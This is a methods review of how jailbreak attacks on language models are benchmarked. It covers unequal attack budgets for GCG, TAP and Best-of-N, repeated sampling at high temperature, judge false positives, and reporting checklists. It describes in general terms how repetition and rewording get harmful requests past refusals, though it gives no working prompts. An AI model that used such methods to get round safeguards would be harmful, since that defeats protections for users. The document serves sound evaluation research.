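Chouldechova and colleagues found that a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat gave them unequal numbers of attempts. GCG, which searches for effective token substitutions, had a success rate of 31%, while a rival that samples replies under many generation settings had 89%. The comparison scored GCG on one reply per request, generated after 500 search steps, but scored the rival on the best of 392 replies. With 392 attempts, even a 1% chance of success per attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one success.

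They conclude that the two rates cannot show which attack is more effective. This is true of the chance of success per reply, but an attacker with limited computing power might care more about success per unit of compute. In *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) estimate that GCG's single reply takes less than 0.01% of its total compute. By that estimate, 392 replies would take less than 4% of the compute of one GCG run, so the rival may well be more effective for the compute it uses. The original comparison could have supported that claim if it had measured compute.

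An attack's average single-attempt success rate doesn't determine its best-of-many rate, which also depends on how the chance of success varies between requests. If the model always complies with 20 requests out of 100 and never with the other 80, both rates are 20%, however many attempts the attacker makes. If every request has an independent 20% chance of success on each attempt, the single-attempt rate is still 20%, but the best-of-many rate passes 99% after 21 attempts.

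Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect when they sampled 49 replies to each of 100 requests. They varied the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. The single-attempt rate stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the best-of-49 rate rose steadily as the temperature increased, because more requests had a small chance of success instead of practically none.

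Simple repetition can therefore rival elaborate attacks. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat unaltered, 50 times each at a high temperature, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 published attacks had reached 88% with about 50 attempts, under a slightly different judge. Anyone who reports a best-of-many rate for a new attack should show that it beats repeating the unaltered requests.

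In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B once each, and it refused them all. With 100 replies per request, one of their judges found at least one success for half of the requests. A 0.7% chance of success per reply would explain both results, because it gives about a 50% chance of at least one success in 100 replies and a 71% chance of none in 50 single replies. A robust training method could therefore look perfect when each request is tried once and still fail against a user who keeps trying. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues found that counting repeated samples can change which of two models ranks as safer.

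### Unequal attack budgets

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, gave 11 attacks the same limit on calls to the target model. They point out that attacks tested with the same dataset and judge can still have different budgets, because most evaluations keep each attack's original search settings. The table compares two of the attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, using 200 HarmBench requests. TAP uses a second language model to plan its prompts, and Best-of-N makes random changes to the same prompt.

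| Calls allowed per request | TAP | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60.5% | 43.5% |
| 100 | 91.5% | 96.0% |

TAP's lead at 5 calls is about 3.5 standard errors, assuming the two rates are independent. Best-of-N's lead at 100 calls is only 1.9 standard errors, so it is uncertain whether Best-of-N overtakes TAP, but TAP's large early lead clearly disappears.

Two attacks that make the same number of calls to the target model can use different amounts of compute. The ReNeLLM attack needed only 3.9 calls to the target on average, but it called its own prompt-writing model many more times. He and colleagues count target calls because providers restrict them and because outsiders cannot measure the compute of a closed model. Compute would be a better measure for an attacker who has downloaded the weights and can query the model without limit.

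Nguyen and colleagues found a larger reversal on the model Vicuna. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request led an attack that uses a fixed fictional scenario by 32 points, but trailed it by 50 points when both were limited to five replies per request. The researchers had also cut the rewriting attack's parallel searches from five to one, so the limit on replies may not explain the whole change.

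Some benchmarks leave budgets unequal on purpose. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) runs each attack with the budget from its original paper and reports token use next to the success rate. This is the right design for checking whether a published result holds up, but readers cannot rank the attacks by success rate alone.

The attacker's budget also affects how defences rank. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) found that an attacker with ten adaptive attempts had a success rate 8 to 40 percentage points higher than a fixed set of prompts. They also found that one of two defences that had looked equal was about twice as easy to defeat as the other.

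### Small sets of requests

In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) find serious problems at all three stages of a safety evaluation: the dataset, the attack, and the generation and judging of replies.

Most datasets have 100 to 500 harmful requests, and some papers use as few as 40 or 50. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 42% to 58%. If two defences have attack success rates near 50% and each is tested on 150 requests, the rates must differ by more than 11 points for an unpaired test to detect the gap. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, add that the usual error bars, which assume a normal distribution, are typically too narrow with fewer than a few hundred items.

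Beyer and colleagues also present the case for small datasets. Strong attacks on language models are slow, larger datasets would shut out researchers with little computing power, and 50 requests are plenty to show that an attack nearly always works. This is a good defence of papers that report large effects, but not of papers that claim a five-point lead.

Reworded versions of one request, like training runs that share an arbitrary choice, give correlated results, so they add less information than the same number of independent requests. Miller therefore recommends clustered standard errors for questions that come in related groups. If 50 requests are each worded ten ways, and the correlation between wordings of the same request is 0.5, the clustered standard error is 2.3 times the ordinary one, and the 500 prompts are about as informative as 91 independent ones. On a reading test with many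 questions per passage, Miller found that the clustered error was three times the ordinary one.

The attack and the replies are random too. Bayoumi and colleagues repeated two attack runs on 100 requests with a new seed and got the same totals, 72 and 48 successes, although about a quarter of the individual outcomes had changed. The totals matched by chance, since two runs typically differ by about five successes if a quarter of outcomes flip independently. That difference implies that the attack alone gives one run's success rate a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. AutoAttack's standard deviation was below 0.02 points on most of the image classifiers that Croce and colleagues tested.

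Miller's remedy is to sample several replies per prompt and average their scores. In an example where all levels of difficulty are equally common, sampling two replies per prompt instead of one reduces the variance by a third, and sampling four reduces it by half. The average still estimates the single-attempt rate, whereas keeping only the best reply would estimate a different quantity.

Researchers can also remove the randomness with greedy decoding (a temperature of zero), which always takes the model's most likely next token. HarmBench does this. Miller advises against it because it can bias the result. For example, if the chance of success varies evenly between 0 and two thirds across requests, and greedy decoding turns each chance into its more likely outcome, the success rate falls from 33% to 25% for the same model. Beyer and colleagues object that deployed chatbots normally sample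 their replies, so greedy tests tend to make models look safer than they are in use.

### Details of the attack code

For the attack stage, Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama 3.1 8B several times with slightly different setups, each of which they think a careful researcher might use.

| Setup | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Meta's chat template, strict token filter, 16-bit weights | 77% |
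| Template from the Hugging Face library | 85% |
| Token filter from a common GCG implementation | 78% |
| Non-ASCII characters allowed | 73% |
| 8-bit weights | 71% |
| No system prompt | 47% |

With a system prompt (text the developer places before the user's message), the attack success rate ranges from 71% to 85%. The difference between 77% and 78% could easily be noise, but the 30-point drop without a system prompt is far too large to be. If a paper tested its own defence without a system prompt but quoted the baseline from a paper that used one, most of the apparent gain could come from the missing system prompt.

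Bugs can also make a model look robust. In another test, on Llama 2 7B, a mistake in handling a space token reduced GCG's success rate by 28%. Such mistakes are hard to notice because the code still runs and the space does not appear in the printed text.

### Errors by the judge

Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, $t$ the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and $f$ its false-positive rate, the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. For single attempts, the expected measured rate is

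$$R = t\,\alpha + f\,(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a judge can make two equally safe models appear different. Both models have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. On model A, it correctly labels 76% of successful attacks as successes and wrongly labels 16% of failed attacks as successes, so the measured rate is 46%. On model B, the figures are 90% and 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. Using the same judge for both models therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

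Beyer and colleagues scored more than five million replies with HarmBench's classifier and with a judge from StrongREJECT, another benchmark. The attack success rates from the two judges differed by up to 25 percentage points on some attacks and up to 24 on some models. A gap of that size could reverse most rankings, though it does not show which judge is wrong.

Nguyen and colleagues report an extreme case in which attacks that translated the request into a rarely used language had a 96.0% success rate under keyword matching, which counts any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success. The rate was 2.7% under a language-model judge that also considered how specific and convincing the reply was. They checked 50 of Vicuna's replies by hand and found that 31 had merely translated the request back into English.

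In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) compared four judges with the majority vote of three people on 596 replies. In the table, precision is the share of the judge's positive verdicts that the people agreed with, and recall is the share of real successes that the judge found. The last column follows from these two figures.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Resulting success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
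| Human majority | | | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

The last three are small general-purpose models. Gao gave them a short instruction without tuning its wording, so they probably do worse than a carefully designed judge would. Even so, two papers could report success rates of 3% and 53% for the same replies.

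Gao suggests multiplying the measured rate by the judge's precision. For the HarmBench classifier this gives 44%, close to the human figure. For Qwen2.5-7B it gives only 8%, because precision doesn't account for successes the judge misses.

Precision also changes with the model under test, which matters for robust training. Gao's figures imply that the HarmBench classifier wrongly accepted about 16% of harmless replies. Suppose a defence lowers the true success rate to 5% and the judge's error rates stay the same. The classifier would then report 20%, and multiplying by the old precision would still give 17%. Solving the formula above for the true rate works better:

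$$\alpha = \frac{R-f}{t-f}$$

This gives 5%. It requires human labels on replies the judge rejected as well as those it accepted, and separate error rates for each model and attack if the rates differ. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's errors in this detail.

### False positives in long searches

When an attack stops at the first reply that the judge accepts, each extra attempt adds another chance of a false positive. If the judge has a 1% false-positive rate and its mistakes are independent, a search of up to 100 replies has a 63% chance of ending in a false success, even if the model never complies. If the mistakes always occur on the same few requests, fewer searches are affected.

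False positives from the judge could also explain the 50% success rate that Nguyen and colleagues found with repeated requests. If their judge scored all 100 replies independently, a false-positive rate of 0.7% per reply could alone have produced that figure. Keyword matching gave a 100% success rate on the same experiment, and some of the replies were incoherent or unrelated to the request.

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, examined how often such successes are real. They ran five attacks on four models, using 100 requests from HarmBench, and collected 6,642 human labels. They then tested four other judges on a subset split equally between harmful and harmless replies. The judges' accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. The HarmBench classifier, for example, was right on 45% of the replies that Llama 3.1 8B gave to unaltered requests,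 and on 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

These figures measure the judges' accuracy only on replies that a StrongREJECT judge had already called harmful, because Schwinn and colleagues labelled just these replies to save effort. The sample therefore leaves out plain refusals, which are easy to recognize, and keeps the harmless replies that had fooled at least one judge.

Suppose 500 of 10,000 replies are harmful. Two judges each flag 90% of the harmful replies and wrongly flag 475 of the 9,500 harmless ones, so both are about 95% accurate. Suppose also that 380 of their false positives are the same replies. Among the replies flagged by the first judge, the second still flags 90% of the harmful ones but clears only 95 of the 475 harmless ones, or 20%. On a balanced sample of these replies, the second judge's accuracy would be 55%.

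The audit's summary of its labels also contains an error. Schwinn and colleagues report 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless replies, but give the shares as 78% harmful and 22% harmless. The counts imply the reverse, and they are probably right, because the paper notes that the most harmless ratings were the most common. If so, people judged only about 22% of the labelled replies harmful, although the first judge had called all of them harmful.

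Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested judges on human-labelled replies that no single judge had preselected. On 400 replies, including refusals, the HarmBench classifier agreed with the human labels on 88.3% and StrongREJECT's method on 89.5%. The best of six judges, JADES, reached 92.3%, although its developers had also built that dataset. Agreement was also high on a second set of 330 replies without refusals, where JADES reached 95.2%. JailbreakBench's judge was 85.5% accurate on the second set, but only 64.7% of the attacks it counted as successful had succeeded according to the human labels.

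The two studies can both be right because they apply to different situations. Mu's results describe judges on a mixed set of replies and are more relevant to single attempts. The audit is more informative about long searches, which select replies that a judge accepts. In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, Best-of-N, which can try thousands of variations, looked like the strongest attack but became the weakest after they corrected for precision. The study by He and colleagues also used an automated judge, so false positives may account for part of Best-of-N's late lead over TAP. Even JADES had a false-positive rate of 5.8% on Mu's first dataset. At that rate, independent mistakes would produce a false success in 45% of ten-reply searches.

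Schwinn and colleagues found that evaluations become more reliable if the search continues until it finds several accepted replies per request. Adding more judges helped less, since the judges often gave the same wrong answer.

Some judges instead miss real successes more often than they accept failures. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a combination of three automated evaluators was tested on 600 human-labelled replies. It wrongly accepted 2.3% of failures and missed 23.6% of real successes. The miss rate was 33% in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity, so a model weak on biology would look safer than one equally weak on cybersecurity.

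### What the toolkits fix

HarmBench, JailbreakBench and AdversariaLLM standardize different parts of the evaluation. HarmBench and JailbreakBench are benchmarks with their own sets of requests, and *AdversariaLLM* (Beyer, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2025) is a software toolbox that includes both sets.

| | HarmBench | JailbreakBench | AdversariaLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 510, split into 100 for validation and 410 for testing | 100 | six datasets, including two for over-refusal |
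| Replies | greedy decoding, 512 tokens | run settings stored | corrected chat templates, repeated sampling supported, exact tokens stored |
| Judge | its own trained classifier | a language model with a fixed instruction | 13 judges from earlier work |
| Attack budget | not equalized | not equalized | calls, time and compute recorded |

HarmBench fixes the length of replies because Mazeika and colleagues found that this setting alone could change success rates by up to 30% under keyword matching. They also found that many earlier judges could not handle unusual cases, such as a reply that begins with a refusal and then complies. HarmBench forbids tuning attacks or defences on its test requests.

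JailbreakBench has few requests, which limits its precision, and they may now be too easy for models to refuse. Bayoumi and colleagues dropped it because, without an adaptive attack, their two undefended models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, refused almost all of its requests. The attack success rate was 2.2%, which left almost no room for a defence to reduce it.

AdversariaLLM focuses on the attack code. Some attacks search over tokens and can find sequences that no typed text would produce, so a user could never send them. AdversariaLLM's filter checks the whole conversation, and in 94% of 3,000 GCG runs it found such sequences that the usual filters had passed. AdversariaLLM also corrects how models process several prompts at once. With this correction, Llama 3.1 8B's greedy replies generated in batches matched those generated one at a time in 71% of cases, compared with 19% with the standard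 software.

The AdversariaLLM toolbox records the compute used to find a prompt separately from the compute used to sample replies, so researchers can compare GCG and Best-of-N under several definitions of a budget. It warns users when their settings differ from those of the original paper, but lets them choose the budget definition and any of 13 judges. Two papers that use the toolbox can therefore report attack success rates that should not be compared.

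## Reporting checklists and whether they are followed

A reviewer could spot many of these confounds if papers reported the right details. Several checklists are meant to ensure that they do, but each covers only some of the confounds, and the evidence is mixed on whether checklists change what researchers do.

### A checklist for attacks

Nine researchers, including Mądry, Tsipras, Athalye and Carlini, wrote *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* because others kept breaking new defences soon after publication. Its checklist has 25 items, and for each one the researchers knew of several flawed evaluations that it would have exposed. The table groups the main items by the error they help to prevent.

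| Error | Items |
|---|---|
| A claim too vague to refute | State what the attacker wants, knows and may change; report clean accuracy; say whether the defence works only for images |
| An attack that is badly set up | Check that doubling the number of steps breaks no more images; start from random points; report all attack settings |
| Gradient masking | Check that many steps beat one step; try attacks without gradients, attacks prepared on another network, and random noise; raise the limit until accuracy falls to guessing |
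| An attack unsuited to the defence | Design an attack for the complete defence; attack a version without the protective parts; try whatever broke similar defences |
| Comparison with a refuted result | Quote an earlier defence's accuracy under the strongest attack on it so far |
| Mistakes that outsiders cannot find | Release the code and the exact network tested |

Accuracy should fall to the level of random guessing once the limit on pixel changes reaches half the range of pixel values, because the attacker can then turn any picture solid grey. The checklist item on code saves other researchers a lot of work. When Athalye and colleagues re-tested the defences from a 2018 conference, they spent five times as long rewriting them as attacking them.

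The checklist comes with a warning that its items are neither necessary nor sufficient. A useless defence could satisfy every item, and one of the strongest networks at the time, by Mądry and colleagues, did not satisfy them all.

The checklist has no items on training seeds, baseline tuning, training budgets, checkpoint choice or test set size. Two items seem to come close. One is to compare the defence with earlier work, but it concerns attacks on earlier defences, not how well those defences were trained. The other is to run ablations, but mainly to test the attack, because an attack that still fails after the protective parts are removed is probably faulty.

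These gaps make sense for a checklist meant to catch defences that did not work at all. If a new attack cuts a network's accuracy from 60% to zero, seed variance is irrelevant. The checklist suits claims about individual trained models. The hypothetical laboratory could have satisfied every item even though its smoothing penalty was useless, because its released network was as robust as the paper reported.

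### Checklists for machine learning in general

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has a 16-question checklist for 2026 that covers some of what is missing. The conference rejects papers that omit the checklist and publishes the answers with accepted papers. Three of the questions apply directly to comparisons of training methods.

For the question on experimental settings, authors should report the data splits and hyperparameters (settings such as weight decay) and how they chose them. For the question on statistical significance, they should report error bars, confidence intervals or tests, at least for the main claims. They should also state which source of variation the error bars capture and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error. For the question on compute, they should report the compute used for each run and in total, and whether the whole project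 used more than the reported experiments. A large difference can reveal unreported tuning, although it does not show which method was tuned.

Authors can answer "yes" to all three and still publish an unfair comparison. The checklist does not specify which variation the error bars must cover, so reporting the tiny spread over attack seeds would satisfy it. Croce and colleagues measured that spread partly to satisfy an earlier reproducibility checklist. This was appropriate for a benchmark of fixed networks but would not be for a paper on a training method.

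Two other checklists cover the number of runs in more detail. McGill University's *Machine Learning Paper Reproducibility Checklist* has an item for the exact number of training and evaluation runs. The checklist that Dodge and colleagues introduced for language research also has one for the number of tuning trials. Neither requires the number of trials for each method, so a paper could report fifty trials for its own method and not mention that the baseline had none.

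### Recommendations for language models

In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer and colleagues make recommendations for each stage of a safety evaluation. New datasets should include a small development set for quick experiments and a full set for main claims, with separate parts for robust training and testing. Their maintainers should release new test requests regularly, perhaps every quarter. Papers should document details such as the chat template and numerical precision, and compare attacks at the same budget or success rate.

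For the final stage, they recommend sampling several replies per prompt, using more than one judge, checking about 100 judgments by hand for each new attack or defence, and always reporting over-refusal with safety. Like the 2019 checklist, these recommendations mostly concern testing finished models. They do not cover fine-tuning seeds or tuning baseline defences.

Beyer and colleagues also present the opposing view that machine learning has advanced despite flawed measurements. Image generation, for example, improved rapidly while researchers used metrics that conflicted with human perception. Like the case for small datasets, this argument holds for large improvements but not for gains of one percentage point.

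### What the checklists cover

| Confound | *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* | NeurIPS | Beyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-set noise | no | partly, any error bar will do | yes |
| Seed variance | no | partly, any error bar will do | no |
| Choice of checkpoint | no | partly, through the question on settings | no |
| Undertuned baseline | no | partly, through the question on settings | no |
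| Unequal training budgets | no | partly, reported but not matched | no |
| Gain credited to the wrong component | no | no | no |
| Weak attack or gradient masking | yes | no | partly |
| Unequal attack budgets | partly, attacks run until they stop improving | no | yes |
| Lost clean accuracy or over-refusal | yes | no | yes |
| Leakage from test data | no | partly, through data splits | yes |
| Errors by the judge | not needed for images | no | yes |

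None of the three fully covers seed variance, checkpoint choice, undertuned baselines, unequal training budgets or wrongly credited gains. These confounds matter most for a claim that one training method is better than another. RobustBench's entry rules do not cover them either, because the rules concern only the finished network.

### A combined checklist

The following twelve items are meant for papers that claim a better robust training method. A reviewer can check each one from the paper and its files.

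1. The abstract gives the threat model and specifies whether the claim is about a released network, a training procedure or a single component.
2. The paper gives the number of training seeds for every method and the result of every run, including failed ones. Each ± figure has a label that says whether it is a standard deviation or a standard error, and whether it covers training seeds or attack seeds.
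3. The paper gives the number of tuning trials for every method, the ranges searched, and the validation score that decided the winner.
4. One table shows the final settings of all methods side by side, including weight decay, learning-rate schedule, batch size and weight averaging. For language models, it also shows the base model, the trainable layers and the chat template.
5. The same rule for choosing a checkpoint applies to every method and uses held-out data instead of the test set.
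6. The paper gives the training compute, number of weights and training data for every method, and includes at least one comparison in which all three match.
7. An ablation removes the new component, leaves everything else unchanged, and has as many seeds as the full method.
8. The test uses a standard attack suite without modifications and names its version. If the method changes more than the training loss, the paper also reports an adaptive attack and shows that doubling its steps makes no difference.
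9. Each robust accuracy appears next to the clean accuracy of the same network. Each attack success rate appears next to an over-refusal rate measured with the same chat template.
10. A public file contains the result for each test input in each run, and the paper gives a confidence interval for the difference between the methods.
11. The code is public, and so are the weights of every network in the main comparison, including the baselines.
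12. For language models, the paper gives the number of attempts per request, the generation settings, and the judge's error rates on hand-labelled replies from each model.

Most of these items only require researchers to write down what they already know, but items 2, 3 and 7 can require many extra training runs. Suppose a laboratory trains its new method, the ablated version and the baseline five times each, and runs ten tuning trials each for the new method and the baseline, for a total of 35 runs. Pan and Yao needed just under two hours per run for PGD adversarial training on CIFAR-10. At that rate, the 35 runs would take less than three days on one GPU.

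The largest networks take weeks to train, and few laboratories could repeat those runs. NeurIPS accepts "no" as an answer to its question on error bars if producing them would take too much computation. The same exception makes sense here, but reviewers should then treat the result as a claim about one network.

### How often papers report these details

Nobody seems to have counted how many papers on adversarial training report several seeds or confidence intervals. The eleven papers without confidence intervals that Le and Cao surveyed were all about certified robustness. Talluri's review of evaluation practice draws on only nine sources, mostly benchmarks and studies of attacks, so it cannot show what is typical of papers on training methods. Pang and colleagues' survey of 21 papers compared training settings.

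The evidence is better for machine learning as a whole. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, analysed the checklists submitted to NeurIPS in 2019. For 36% of submissions, authors answered that error bars did not apply. Theory papers are too few to explain this, since only 9% of submissions were mainly theoretical. Because 89% of submissions described how the experiments were run, at least a quarter of all submissions must have described experiments while treating error bars as irrelevant.

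Authors' answers are also not always accurate. About 40% of submissions claimed to include code, but reviewers confirmed this for only 71.5% of those submissions. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) found a similar sign of careless answers among 10,405 submissions to language-research conferences. Papers with more "yes" answers were generally accepted more often, but those with "yes" for every item were accepted less often than this trend would predict. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of these authors answered "yes" throughout just to complete the form.

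A completed checklist can still reveal little. In an appendix, for example, *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) goes through the 2019 robustness checklist. Under "threat model", it states that the method has no attack detector and no masked gradients, but does not specify what the attacker may change. It also counts a standard attack as adaptive, although it does include another attack designed for its own model.

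### Whether checklists change practice

Magnusson and colleagues compared checklist answers from accepted papers with other researchers' hand checks of 50 papers, done before the checklist existed. Eight of ten items were reported more often after the checklist was introduced. The comparison probably exaggerates the improvement, because it sets authors' own answers against an independent check. Reporting then barely changed across the four conferences they studied, held in 2020 and 2021.

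The share of accepted NeurIPS papers with released code rose from under 50% in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019, when the conference began to expect it. But ICML only encouraged authors to submit code and still reached 67% in 2019, so part of the increase may reflect a general trend. Pineau and colleagues report no firm evidence that the NeurIPS reproducibility programme improved the quality of papers.

Medical and biological journals have used checklists for longer, and researchers there have tested one in a randomized trial. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* assigned 1,689 manuscripts on animal research either to the journal's normal process or to a request for a completed ARRIVE checklist, a standard list for reporting animal experiments. No manuscript in either group complied fully. Full compliance is a demanding target, since a manuscript with a 95% chance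 of meeting each of the 108 items independently would meet them all only about 0.4% of the time. The results for separate parts of the checklist are more informative. Only the reporting of animal husbandry details improved, with compliance rising from 52.1% to 74.1%.

Stricter enforcement may work better. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* cites a study in which reporting improved at ten *Nature* journals, relative to other journals, after they made a checklist compulsory. That comparison is weaker evidence than a randomized trial, because the journals may have differed in other ways. Beyer and colleagues also favour compulsory rules and want reviewers to reject papers that break them. They propose separate rules for each subfield, because researchers tend to ignore general rules that don't fit their work.

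Even an item that everyone follows may not prevent the error it is meant to catch. Adaptive attacks, which the 2019 checklist recommends, were already routine when Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences. The item on releasing code was more useful, because they studied the code for all thirteen, which was available publicly or on request, to find weaknesses. This is a good reason to put released files ahead of written assurances, as items 10 and 11 of the combined checklist do.

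### Checking the answers

Language models can now do some of the checking. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) tested an assistant that compares an author's NeurIPS checklist answers with the manuscript. In one case, authors had left experimental details to their code repository, and the assistant recommended putting the essential ones in the paper. But the assistant does not run code, and authors could get a more favourable assessment by rewriting their checklist explanations without changing the paper.

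An audit that runs the code is more likely to catch inaccurate reporting. Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, used an AI agent to check 133 tables and figures in 36 accepted papers. For each result, the authors listed the command that produces it, the expected output and any limits on reproducing it. Of the 133 checks, 85 failed, but 68 of those did not lead to a request to the authors, which can happen when, for example, an experiment uses private data or takes too long to repeat. After human review, the audit raised 20 issues in ten papers, including missing code and mismatches between code and paper. The authors' responses and further checks settled all 20, although some results were still only partly reproduced.

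Authors had a strong reason to respond because the conference would not publish a paper with unresolved issues. Similar audits could confirm several items on the combined checklist, such as the number of seeds and the results for each input. They could not show that a comparison was fair, because rerunning an undertuned baseline's code gives the same poor result.

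## How much evidence each kind of claim needs

A paper can report every detail on a checklist and still have too little evidence for its claim. The amount of evidence it needs depends on the claim and the size of the gain.

### The argument for stricter standards

A gap between two methods supports the new one only to the extent that the experiment rules out other explanations. Suppose that one in five new loss functions raises robust accuracy by one point and the rest have no effect. Suppose also that single runs have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and that laboratories announce a success whenever the new method leads by at least half a point. The table shows the share of these announcements that are correct.

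| | One run per method | Five runs per method |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline tuned as well as the new method | 65% | 98% |
| Baseline half a point below its best | 33% | 33% |

Extra runs remove nearly all false claims of improvement when the baselines are well tuned, but they don't help when the baselines are undertuned, because half of the useless methods still pass the threshold.

The second premise is that other factors often change results by as much as the gaps that papers report. In tests by Pang and colleagues, weight decay alone moved accuracy under AutoAttack by 5.8 points. Bouthillier and colleagues found that the total variance on two ordinary learning benchmarks was about as large as years of published improvements. They also repeated whole searches for good settings 20 times, and the searches alone added about as much variance as new starting weights did.

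Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, give a recent example from outside robust training. They fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek and spent several weeks interpreting small accuracy differences between training recipes. Then they trained one configuration with three seeds and got accuracies of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. That range was wider than any effect they had measured, and it overturned five conclusions they had already written down. One accuracy effect survived, a 6.9-point difference estimated across 15 separately trained models.

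The third premise is that researchers can test most of these explanations and can work out beforehand how many runs the extra seeds, equal tuning or ablation will take. This premise is the weakest, because a laboratory may know the number and still be unable to do that many runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that they needed about 11 seeds per recipe to detect a 6.3-point effect reliably and about 40 for a 3.2-point effect, but they could not run even 11.

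If all three premises hold, a paper that claims a small gain should include the tests. This conclusion also assumes that skipping the tests does more harm than running them. Beyer and colleagues give a reason to think so for language models. When each paper tests on its own subset of requests, later researchers have to retrain models and rerun every baseline to compare methods fairly, so the field spends more overall. A laboratory that cannot afford the tests can still publish a narrower claim.

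### Who can afford the tests

Strict standards could shut out researchers with little computing power. When Bouthillier and colleagues repeated the hyperparameter search before each of 100 runs, the experiment took 1,070 hours. Few university groups could do that for every paper, so some good ideas might go unpublished.

But loose standards also favour rich laboratories. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that trying more settings raises the best score even when all the settings are equally good. If reviewers reward the best score, the laboratory that can afford to try the most settings has an advantage.

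Good designs can also need much less compute than the ideal one. Searching for settings once and reusing them for all 100 runs took Bouthillier and colleagues 21 hours. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu, 2023) found that automatic search tools with a budget of ten full training runs could match or beat the best result from sweeps of 125 runs, although some tools were unreliable. A small laboratory can also deliberately handicap its own method, for example with a smaller network. If the method still wins, the comparison is convincing without a perfectly matched baseline.

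None of this helps when a single run takes weeks, and such a paper has to settle for a claim about one network.

### Large effects in small studies

Another objection is that a large effect is visible without many runs, which is part of Beyer and colleagues' case for small datasets. The number of seeds a comparison needs is inversely proportional to the square of the gap between the methods, so a three-point gain needs very few if training is stable.

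This is correct about noise, but bias can also produce large gaps, as with most of TRADES's original nine-point lead, or DACE's 13-point lead under the judge used in its training. A paper reporting a large effect can reasonably use fewer seeds, but it still needs matched settings and, for language models, a second judge.

### Progress on noisy benchmarks

Machine learning has advanced for years with imperfect benchmarks, which may mean that stricter standards are unnecessary. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) provide the best evidence for this in *ImageNot*. They built a dataset as large as ImageNet, but with unrelated classes and web images that no person had checked, and trained nine well-known architectures on it from scratch. The best reached about 60% accuracy, compared with 85% on ImageNet, but all nine ranked in the same order on both. Their improvements over the oldest network were also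 nearly proportional on the two datasets, with a correlation of 0.99.

The result shows that careful comparisons can remain valid even with very noisy data. Salaudeen and Hardt gave every architecture the same tuning budget and fixed the rules in advance, so that they could not keep adjusting a network until it ranked where they expected. These two steps are much of what stricter standards would require.

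The nine networks were also far apart on ImageNet, spanning 28 points, or an average of 3.5 points between neighbours in the ranking. When Salaudeen and Hardt trained them on CIFAR-10 with three seeds each, the error bars of most of the best networks overlapped.

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht et al., 2019) re-tested networks on new images, and small gaps in accuracy held up less well than large ones. On one version of the new test set, none of the 13 best networks moved by more than one place. But four pairs of neighbours swapped, and the two networks in each pair had originally differed by at most 0.1 points. The new test set preserved the broad order but not the order of networks with nearly equal accuracy, which is what many papers on robust training argue about.

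Robustness research is a poor example of a field progressing despite bad measurement. Beyer and colleagues argue that its progress on images has been slow partly because faulty evaluations hid which defences worked.

### Whether later papers correct the errors

A final objection is that reviewers need not demand expensive tests, because later researchers will repeat the important comparisons anyway. This does happen, as when Mao and colleagues repeated comparisons of certified training methods.

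The work of Mao and colleagues also shows why correction can be slow. Papers on certified training often quoted earlier results because rerunning the baselines took a lot of compute, so a poor baseline could stay in use. Some of the errors they corrected were visible only in the code, which few researchers have time to read closely.

Later papers also correct noise much better than they correct bias. If every laboratory undertunes the baseline by half a point, averaging their results still leaves an error of half a point, however many laboratories take part.

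Noise averages out across studies only if laboratories also publish disappointing results. Suppose two methods are equally good and the gap each laboratory measures has a standard deviation of 0.42 points. If laboratories publish only when the new method leads, the published gaps will average about 0.34 points.

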